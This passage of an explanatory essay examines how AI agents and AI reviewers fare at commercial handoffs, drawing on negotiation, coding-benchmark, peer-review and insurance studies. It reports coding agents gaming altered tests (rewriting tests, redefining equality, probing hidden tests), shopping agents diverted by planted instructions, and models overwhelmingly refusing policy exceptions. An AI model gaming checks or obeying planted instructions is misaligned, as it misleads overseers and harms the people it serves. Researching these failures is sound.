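| MIT competition (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 2024: GPT-4o-mini |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues) | 2022: GPT-3.5. 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3. 2025: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues) | 2024: GPT-4o. 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Qwen3 |
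| *Echoing* (Shekkizhar and colleagues) | 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1. 2025: GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *Project Deal* (Anthropic) | 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| *AgenticPay* (Liu and colleagues) | 2024: Llama 3.1. 2025: Qwen3, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |

The clearest improvement is in resistance to manipulation. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using tactics such as fake awards, invented reviews, rumors of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and a planted "emergency" instruction not to contact competitors. Planted instructions often diverted all the payments when GPT-4o was buying, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually immune to every tactic. But two small models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, were still easy to manipulate, and a company trying to save money might well choose a small model.

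It is harder to judge whether agents are getting better at staying within budget. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget in 0.4% of cases, while the newer and generally stronger o3 did so in 2.7%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never proposed a price outside the permitted range. Those tests were probably easier, because the scoring assumes that some price suits both sides, so the agents had less reason to break a limit.

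Capable models still had other weaknesses. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and letting them reason for longer made no difference. GPT-5 had the lowest average rate of echoing among the reasoning models.

### Deals nobody had time to make

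Employees could have sold their own ping-pong balls, but few people would spend an afternoon haggling with colleagues over items worth $12. The agents did the haggling after an interview of less than ten minutes. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for a service like this.

Companies such as Walmart use chatbots to negotiate with their smaller suppliers for the same economic reasons. Agents can also prepare more consistently than people do. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, "NegoMate", the overall winner of the MIT competition, analyzed its goals, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away, according to MIT Sloan. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it reached a deal in 81% of them and ranked near the top for the impression it left on its counterparts.

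Agents can find out things that a customer would otherwise have to phone businesses to learn, such as whether a restaurant has free parking. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Even with an ordinary search, the leading companies' models did better than buying the cheapest matching items without information about parking or other amenities.

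In a market like the one in Anthropic's office, these gains can easily outweigh an occasional mistake, because a buyer can lose only about what he paid for a bag of ping-pong balls. When a discharge leaflet omits a warning, the harm to the patient isn't limited in this way.

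## How far is passing the test from meeting the need?

A hospital wants to know how often a leaflet that passes its tests would also satisfy the ward nurse. Software is the best place to look for an answer, because researchers can run automatic tests on code and then ask the people who would have to use it whether they would accept it.

Open-source projects make this fairly easy. Outsiders submit code changes, called patches, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the shared code. This is a handoff in which the maintainer does the jobs of both the nurse and the procurement officer.

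### Code that passes and code that maintainers want

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, first made the comparison on a small scale. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests that came with the human solutions, and it passed them in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

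Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. Three of the four did their main job correctly, but none came with adequate tests of its own, and three had faulty documentation. Both problems were about as common among the patches that failed. In this tiny sample, passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked but gave hardly any information about the quality of a patch's own tests or documentation.

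METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. A maintainer who expected a draft might have been pleased with them, but merging them because they had passed would have added their defects to the project.

In a larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them which patches came from a machine. The patches were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding problems from the history of open-source software. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and its patch has to pass the tests that came with the real fix. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

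METR also included 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so human judgment at this handoff is noisy too. METR adjusted for this by counting 68% acceptance as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average.

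Some patches were rejected for untidy code or for not following a project's conventions. Others were rejected for the more serious reason that they broke something else or did not fix the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes that many of the rejections were for functional errors of this kind. Such a patch is conforming but unfit, like the leaflet without its kidney warning.

The gap looks larger when METR expresses it in time. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones.

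Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so these results don't mean that half of all AI code is useless. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose faster than acceptance did, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR looked only at models that had been the best available at their release.

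### Research that nobody could test

For much other work, nobody can write a good test in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

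The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. But they tried their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the first results were disappointing, and never fundamentally changed course. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

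AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but not much more useful.

Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A program could have caught this and the agents could then have cut a page, but the papers still would not have answered the authors' questions.

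Two papers are too few to give a failure rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had their own answers to compare it with. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways.

Although these agents failed, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Agents working toward an automatic test have a worse record on this.

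### Agents that know what the test is

A seller usually knows what the buyer will measure, because the contract states it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what coding agents do in that position. It takes existing coding problems and changes their tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a program that recognizes prime numbers, while the altered test requires the program to report 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by going against the description, perhaps by adding a line that gives the wrong answer only for 7.

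The agents had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench problems in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two checks contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote programs that changed their answers depending on how often the test had called them, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

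Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary problems. When agents were instead allowed to stop and flag the problem for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Flagging a problem is a way of asking to reopen the terms, so some agents will apparently do that if they have the means and somebody to ask.

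The problem has not gone away with newer models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what it does with these attempts:

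| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust, partly because it has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more. The highest estimate is also more than 20 times the lowest, even though both come from the same set of tests. METR would have arrived at the highest estimate if it had not looked for cheating.

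METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was probably not far ahead of its best competitors. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A hospital that receives a score from a supplier's agent would normally have neither the logs nor the other evidence.

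### Tests that reject good work

A test can also reject work that the buyer would have wanted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems.

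The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of solving the problem. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who fixed the fault completely but called the function something else would fail. In another case, the original fix dealt with three faults and the test checked for all three, but the description mentioned only one.

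A maintainer would probably waive such a detail, much as Mann's buyers waived faulty paperwork, but an automatic test can't.

Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, these flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI, a research organization, put the share of flawed problems lower, at 5% to 10%. In METR's study, maintainers looked at failed AI patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had wrongly rejected work on only one. METR did not choose those patches at random. OpenAI examined problems that models were failing, so its 59.4% figure is weak evidence about the average problem.

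Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the problem description did not require. OpenAI concluded that the models it examined had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. A model could therefore pass this benchmark by remembering solutions. It could also fail with good code that used a different name from the one the tests expected.

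OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

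### How much of a high score is quality?

Suppose a buyer picks the highest-scoring deliverable. How good is it likely to be? A simple model treats the score as a sum:

Score = quality + noise

Noise here means anything that moves the score without changing the quality, including luck and the seller's tricks. Assume that quality and noise are independent of each other and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For each point that a deliverable scores above average, its quality is then above average by an expected:

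var(quality) ÷ (var(quality) + var(noise))

Here "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for noise, the result is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so most of a high score reflects quality. If optimizing for the score raises the standard deviation of the noise to 2, the result is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2.

In a competition among 100 bids, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With the smaller noise, the winning score is about 2.8 points above average and the winner's expected quality is 2.2 points above. With the larger noise, the winning score is 5.6 points above average and the expected quality only 1.1. A buyer who saw only the scores might think the market had improved, even though the winner's expected quality advantage had halved.

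This damage comes from differences in how much sellers inflate their scores. If every translation firm inflated its readability score by ten points, the hospital could still tell which firm was best, though a fixed pass mark of 60 would let more bad leaflets through.

The result also depends on the assumption that quality and noise are independent, and they may be correlated in either direction. Weak sellers may have more reason to inflate their scores than good ones, which would make the correlation negative. If the correlation between quality and the larger noise is −0.5, their covariance is −1. Adding this once to the top of the fraction and twice to the bottom gives (1 − 1) ÷ (5 − 2) = 0, so the score carries no information about quality.

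But a tool that makes scores easier to raise can also remove noise from them. A good programmer who writes poor English may look worse on paper than he is, and an AI system that tidies his letter lets an employer judge him more fairly. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes, so finding out which happens requires looking at a real market.

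### When anyone can write a good letter

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied such a market on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short letter. An employer may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

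The economists had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a letter. Those who took longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

The letters themselves had little value to an employer, who wanted a website. They were useful because a careless applicant would not bother to write a good one. Once a language model could write a good letter in seconds, the letters got better and employers gave them less attention.

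| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Value to employers of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one extra point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |

The dollar values show how much an applicant would have had to cut his price to gain the same advantage. The last row, derived from Galdin and Silbert's estimates, is the closest to the formula above because it gives the value of a single point. That value fell by almost two-thirds as the scores spread out. Among letters written with the website's AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had spent less time on them. Letters also stopped predicting whether the hired applicant would complete the job successfully.

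Galdin and Silbert used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market without letters, in which this information was lost completely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers' overall gains from trade rose by a little under 1% because they paid lower wages, but workers as a group were worse off.

Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake than a letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same website around April 2023, when it introduced its AI writing tool. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%. The study found no change in how many jobs employers filled or how many the workers completed,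 though it covered only the first few months. A shift toward reputation may also make it harder for newcomers to find work.

Better information usually costs more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports an experiment in which candidates' use of AI caused information losses equivalent to 4% to 9% more screening errors, and evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background investigations, rose by 6% to 9%.

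The same could happen to the documents sellers send at a handoff. Suppose the hospital asks each translation firm to describe how it would handle an insulin leaflet. A thoughtful page used to show that someone at the firm had read the leaflet and knew the subject. If every firm's agent can produce such a page, the hospital learns much less from it, even when every sentence is true.

### From code to leaflets

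The percentages from software don't transfer to other kinds of work. Large open-source projects have unusually strict standards, because hundreds of people have to keep working on the same code. Some of the faults that lead maintainers to reject code would not matter in a leaflet, since nobody has to build on it later. For such work, the software results may overstate the gap between passing the test and meeting the need.

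In other ways, the studies probably understate the gap. A software test runs the program and checks what it does, whereas a readability score does not measure meaning. The agents in these studies also had nothing to sell, while a translation firm's agent would have a commercial reason to pass. It might also have thousands of earlier deliveries from which to learn what the hospital's checks miss.

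Measurements are usually a good guide for machine parts, and the gap depends mostly on properties that nobody measures, such as how the steel will hold up after five years. Consultants' reports are more like the research papers, because a reader needs to know the subject to tell whether the work answers the question. The two rejected papers show that an agent can do a lot of competent work without answering the question, but they don't show how often this happens.

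A buyer could get a better figure from its own deliveries. The hospital might have a nurse read 50 randomly chosen leaflets that had passed every test and count those she would refuse to hand to a patient. If she refused five, the best estimate would be that one passing leaflet in ten is unfit. If she refused none, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 18 leaflets in a delivery of 300.

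## Can an AI reviewer replace the human one?

A nurse who reads 50 of 300 leaflets can estimate how many are unfit, but the other 250 reach patients unchecked. An AI reviewer could read all 300 and compare each with the English original. The hospital could also tell it things the contract leaves out, for example that many of the patients are over 70 and take several medicines.

An AI review would cost very little. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) paid about 12 cents each time Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a code change at a high effort setting. At that price, reviewing 300 leaflets would cost $36, compared with $12,000 for human checks at $40 each. By Deming's rule, if a missed fault costs $1,000, a 12-cent check that finds only half the faults pays for itself once more than about one leaflet in 4,000 is faulty. A leaflet might cost more to review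 than a code change, but even at a hundred times the price, each review would cost $12, well below the nurse's $40.

### Where AI reviewers did better than people

AI's clearest advantage over human reviewers is in checking bills. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with lawyers and billing specialists who review law firms' invoices line by line. The best model was right about whether to approve an invoice 92% of the time, while experienced lawyers were right at most 72% of the time. On individual lines, the best model had an F-score of 81% and the best human group 43%. An F-score combines the share of bad lines that a reviewer catches with the share of its flags that are right. The average cost of reviewing an invoice fell from $4.27 to a few cents.

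The evidence from software is more mixed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 old changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per review. A model from five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

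The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, drew half their sample from bugs that human reviewers had caught and half from bugs that had slipped through review. The human catch rate was therefore 50% by design, and comparing it with the agent's 72% isn't fair. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, and it missed about a fifth of those they had caught. Using both would have caught 82.1% of the sample.

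For finding errors in research papers, the closest human comparison is the *BMJ* reviewers, who found about three in ten of the major errors planted in the manuscripts they reviewed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different, but the best system's lead is large.

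How well an AI reviewer catches errors depends heavily on the system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Two freely downloadable reviewers, both tuned for machine-learning papers, caught less than 3% of all the planted errors. A seller who says "an AI reviewed this" could have used either kind.

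*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI and human reviews of the same papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider a stricter standard for the AI. But the limit may also have raised the AI's average by discouraging minor complaints.

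About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised, and most of these were correct. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had opened the paper's code to check it against the text, which the scientist seldom did because it took so long.

### False alarms

A reviewer can catch more faults simply by objecting more often. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the best-rated human reviewers. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air quality had not corrected for a known bias in its climate models, although the paper included an equation correcting for it.

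*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a similar rate of false alarms for an AI checker run on published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged, or 83%. The checker caught 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted.

Prescriptions seem harder. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* compared a pharmacist, an AI system and the two together on 91 scenarios involving prescribing errors. The pair did best, but its precision was only 0.57, so more than two in five of its flags were wrong. On errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

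Neither Litvak nor Yang, He and colleagues measured false alarms. A buyer needs to know the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate, because somebody has to look into each objection. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers on open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made, a significantly smaller share than for human reviewers. Some of the suggestions they didn't adopt may have been good, but reading them still took time.

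### Work that has already passed its tests

Most of these trials used ordinary errors, but Shen and colleagues studied something closer to conforming but unfit work. They took 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Using stricter tests and their own checks, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong ones. Two smaller Claude models also accepted about half of the wrong patches at high effort.

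If these rates held for the hospital's 300 leaflets and 30 were unfit, the AI reviewer would flag about 32, roughly half of them correctly. A nurse could read all 32 in a morning, but 13 or 14 unfit leaflets would still go out to patients with the AI reviewer's approval.

The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have called for what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which develops a tool that reviews code this way, though that would give them a reason to report better results than these.

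*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports a much worse result for prose, from a study of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Like leaflets, these files are ordinary text that can't be tested by running it. The researchers collected 1,962 valid concerns that people had raised when reviewing changes to such files, then gave the same changes to three AI review products, along with the full contents of each project. The products raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. They tended to comment on structure and missed rules that were untrue, unnecessary or out of date.

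The AI reviewers may have concentrated on the surrounding code, because these products were built mainly for code and most of the instruction files arrived as part of larger changes. A reviewer with specific instructions for checking such files might do much better. People weren't reviewing very reliably either, since 72% of the changes in the wider sample received no substantive review from anyone.

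### When two checkers miss the same faults

A hospital worried about a single AI reviewer might add a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same leaflets. Suppose each reviewer misses a share q of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Then:

Share that both miss = q² + r × q(1 − q)

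The first term is what both would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra amount due to correlation. If each reviewer misses 20% of the faults, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Share of faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.39 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20. A second reviewer would catch 16 of those if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, but only 8 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

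The 0.39 in the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of any two judges on a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The study estimates that the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges, which follows from the standard formula 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). Mixing models from different developers may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

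Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

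These percentages cover only cases in which both models are wrong, so they can't be used as r in the formula. They are more relevant when the seller's AI writes a leaflet and the buyer's AI checks it. If the original doesn't make clear whether a dose is for adults or children, and both models assume adults, the reviewer won't flag the assumption. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

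In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar nine AI judges were to the models they graded. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Meta model as 67% correct, although the Meta model did better on a version of the test with known answers (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. They tested models from 2024, so the figures may have changed, but the trend gives buyers reason to doubt that better models will be more independent.

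The correlation figures may overstate how often models make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that nearly every model got wrong in the same way and found that the answer key was sometimes wrong. Combining systems also helped Litvak. The best one caught 71 of his errors and all of them together caught 93, though pooling their output would also have pooled their false alarms.

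Human reviewers seem to be more varied than AI reviewers. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, a criticism from one AI reviewer matched a criticism from another in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised less than half of the points that the human reviewers made. Asking the same model twice probably adds even less, since no verdicts changed when Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of their reviews.

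Shared errors could also be most common where the hospital most needs help. The machine translations that Martos and colleagues tested were far worse in Somali than in Spanish. If AI reviewers have the same weakness, they would be least reliable on the leaflets with the most errors.

### A preference for AI-written text

An AI reviewer may also judge sellers by how their documents sound. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between human-written descriptions of products and research papers and versions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the AI-written versions. A small translation firm whose owner writes her own bids could lose work this way, although the AI-written texts in the experiment came from models that are now very old.

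A buyer probably wouldn't reduce the problem much by using a different company's model from the seller's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that the models shared a preference for AI-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

Other studies do find that models favor their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges had to score against written criteria, and it was stronger when a judge recognized the text as its own. But the bias is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better, and that early studies did not separate this from bias. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put a judge's own name on some of the work it was grading,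 and the scores from four leading models did not change significantly overall. The general preference for AI-written text therefore looks like the larger worry for a buyer.

Sellers can also influence an AI reviewer through the deliverable itself. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) cites research showing that how a question is framed can sway a model's judgment, and Yang, He and colleagues saw review agents accept misleading comments in the code they were checking. Misleading descriptions fool people too, but a seller may be able to buy access to the model the hospital uses and practice on it, which it can't do with the hospital's nurse.

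Suppose the translation firm runs that model on every draft and revises until the model flags nothing more. Many of the changes would make the leaflets better for patients. But the hospital's own review would then find almost nothing, because the remaining faults would be ones the model misses. The hospital might take the clean results to mean that the leaflets were safe.

### Which of the four jobs can it do?

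AI reviewers are already good at detecting breaches of written terms, as the invoice study shows, but they can still make bad mistakes. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped entries in a table of facts taken from ten documents, leaving 40 cells wrong. The AI checker confirmed all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them. This was a small test of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it shows why a buyer should look up a few of the references in an AI review.

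It is harder for an AI reviewer to notice when work meets the specification but doesn't meet the need behind it. AI reviewers identified anywhere from about half of the bad Django patches to almost none of the concerns about instruction files. Success seems to depend a lot on whether the need appears in the material the reviewer can read.

AI models have been poor at judging when to grant a waiver. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions to a policy, even where people would have made them. A reviewer that strict would have rejected most of the paperwork in Mann's survey. Training the models on people's explanations of their own decisions brought them closer to human judgment, including in situations the training had not covered.

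AI reviewers of research papers have a related problem. The scientists' most common complaint to Kim, Yoon and colleagues was that the AI criticized practices that are normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that CERN keeps this material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it. The objection was reasonable by general standards of open science, but someone who knew the field would have dropped it.

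None of these trials tests whether an AI reviewer can reopen the terms. The reviewer could easily write to the procurement officer that a readability score is the wrong thing to buy. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 cheated much less once it could flag a faulty test, which suggests that some models would raise such objections if given a way to do so. The officer would still have to read the message and be willing to renegotiate.

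### What better models and more context could fix

Some of what an AI reviewer lacks is easy to supply. In Litvak's experiment, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions he had made by deleting something from the paper, and the reviewers saw only the altered version. The leaflet's missing kidney warning is also an omission, but the hospital can give the reviewer the English original. The reviewer can then find the missing sentence mostly by comparing the two texts.

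Other knowledge takes more work to write down. When Yang, He and colleagues tested agents on a large company's private code instead of open-source projects, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 23% in the company's code, where reviewers more often needed to know about the wider project. The researchers advise companies to give their agents that background. Prompting the agents to explore more widely also raised the catch rate by up to 5.8% and increased the cost by about 10%.

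Giving a reviewer more material isn't always enough. The reviewers of instruction files could see the whole project and still missed nearly everything. Somebody also has to realize that a fact is worth writing down. The man who received a second snowboard in Anthropic's experiment could have told his agent that he already owned one, but it didn't occur to him.

A ward nurse keeps learning what patients misunderstand because they come back and tell her. An AI reviewer could learn some of this from readmission records or follow-up calls to patients. However good the model is, the hospital would still have to record what went wrong and connect each problem to a particular leaflet.

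A better model also faces no consequences when it approves a bad leaflet. The nurse may have to treat the patient who followed it, and a professional translator who signs a certificate risks her reputation. The company selling the AI review could take on some of that risk by agreeing to pay for errors the review misses, but this would depend on how the hospital chooses and pays the company, not on how capable the model is.

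## Does a human approval step preserve the judgment?

Many organizations respond to worries about AI agents by having a person approve the result. For example, the hospital could let agents negotiate, check and deliver its leaflets, and ask its procurement officer to press a button before it makes any payment.

To stop a bad leaflet, the officer would need time to read it, something besides the agent's summary to judge it by, enough knowledge to recognize a fault, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. An approval button provides none of these, and her knowledge will fade without practice.

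### 1.2 seconds per claim

American health insurers had a human approval step long before AI agents. In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, was handling these reviews.

Cigna had a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

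One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient had bone pain, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor read the records and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

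Reviewing a claim properly before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had been paying many smaller ones. Signing denials in bulk made it cheap to refuse those claims. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

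Patients sued Cigna, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors were the ones using the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that the promise could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

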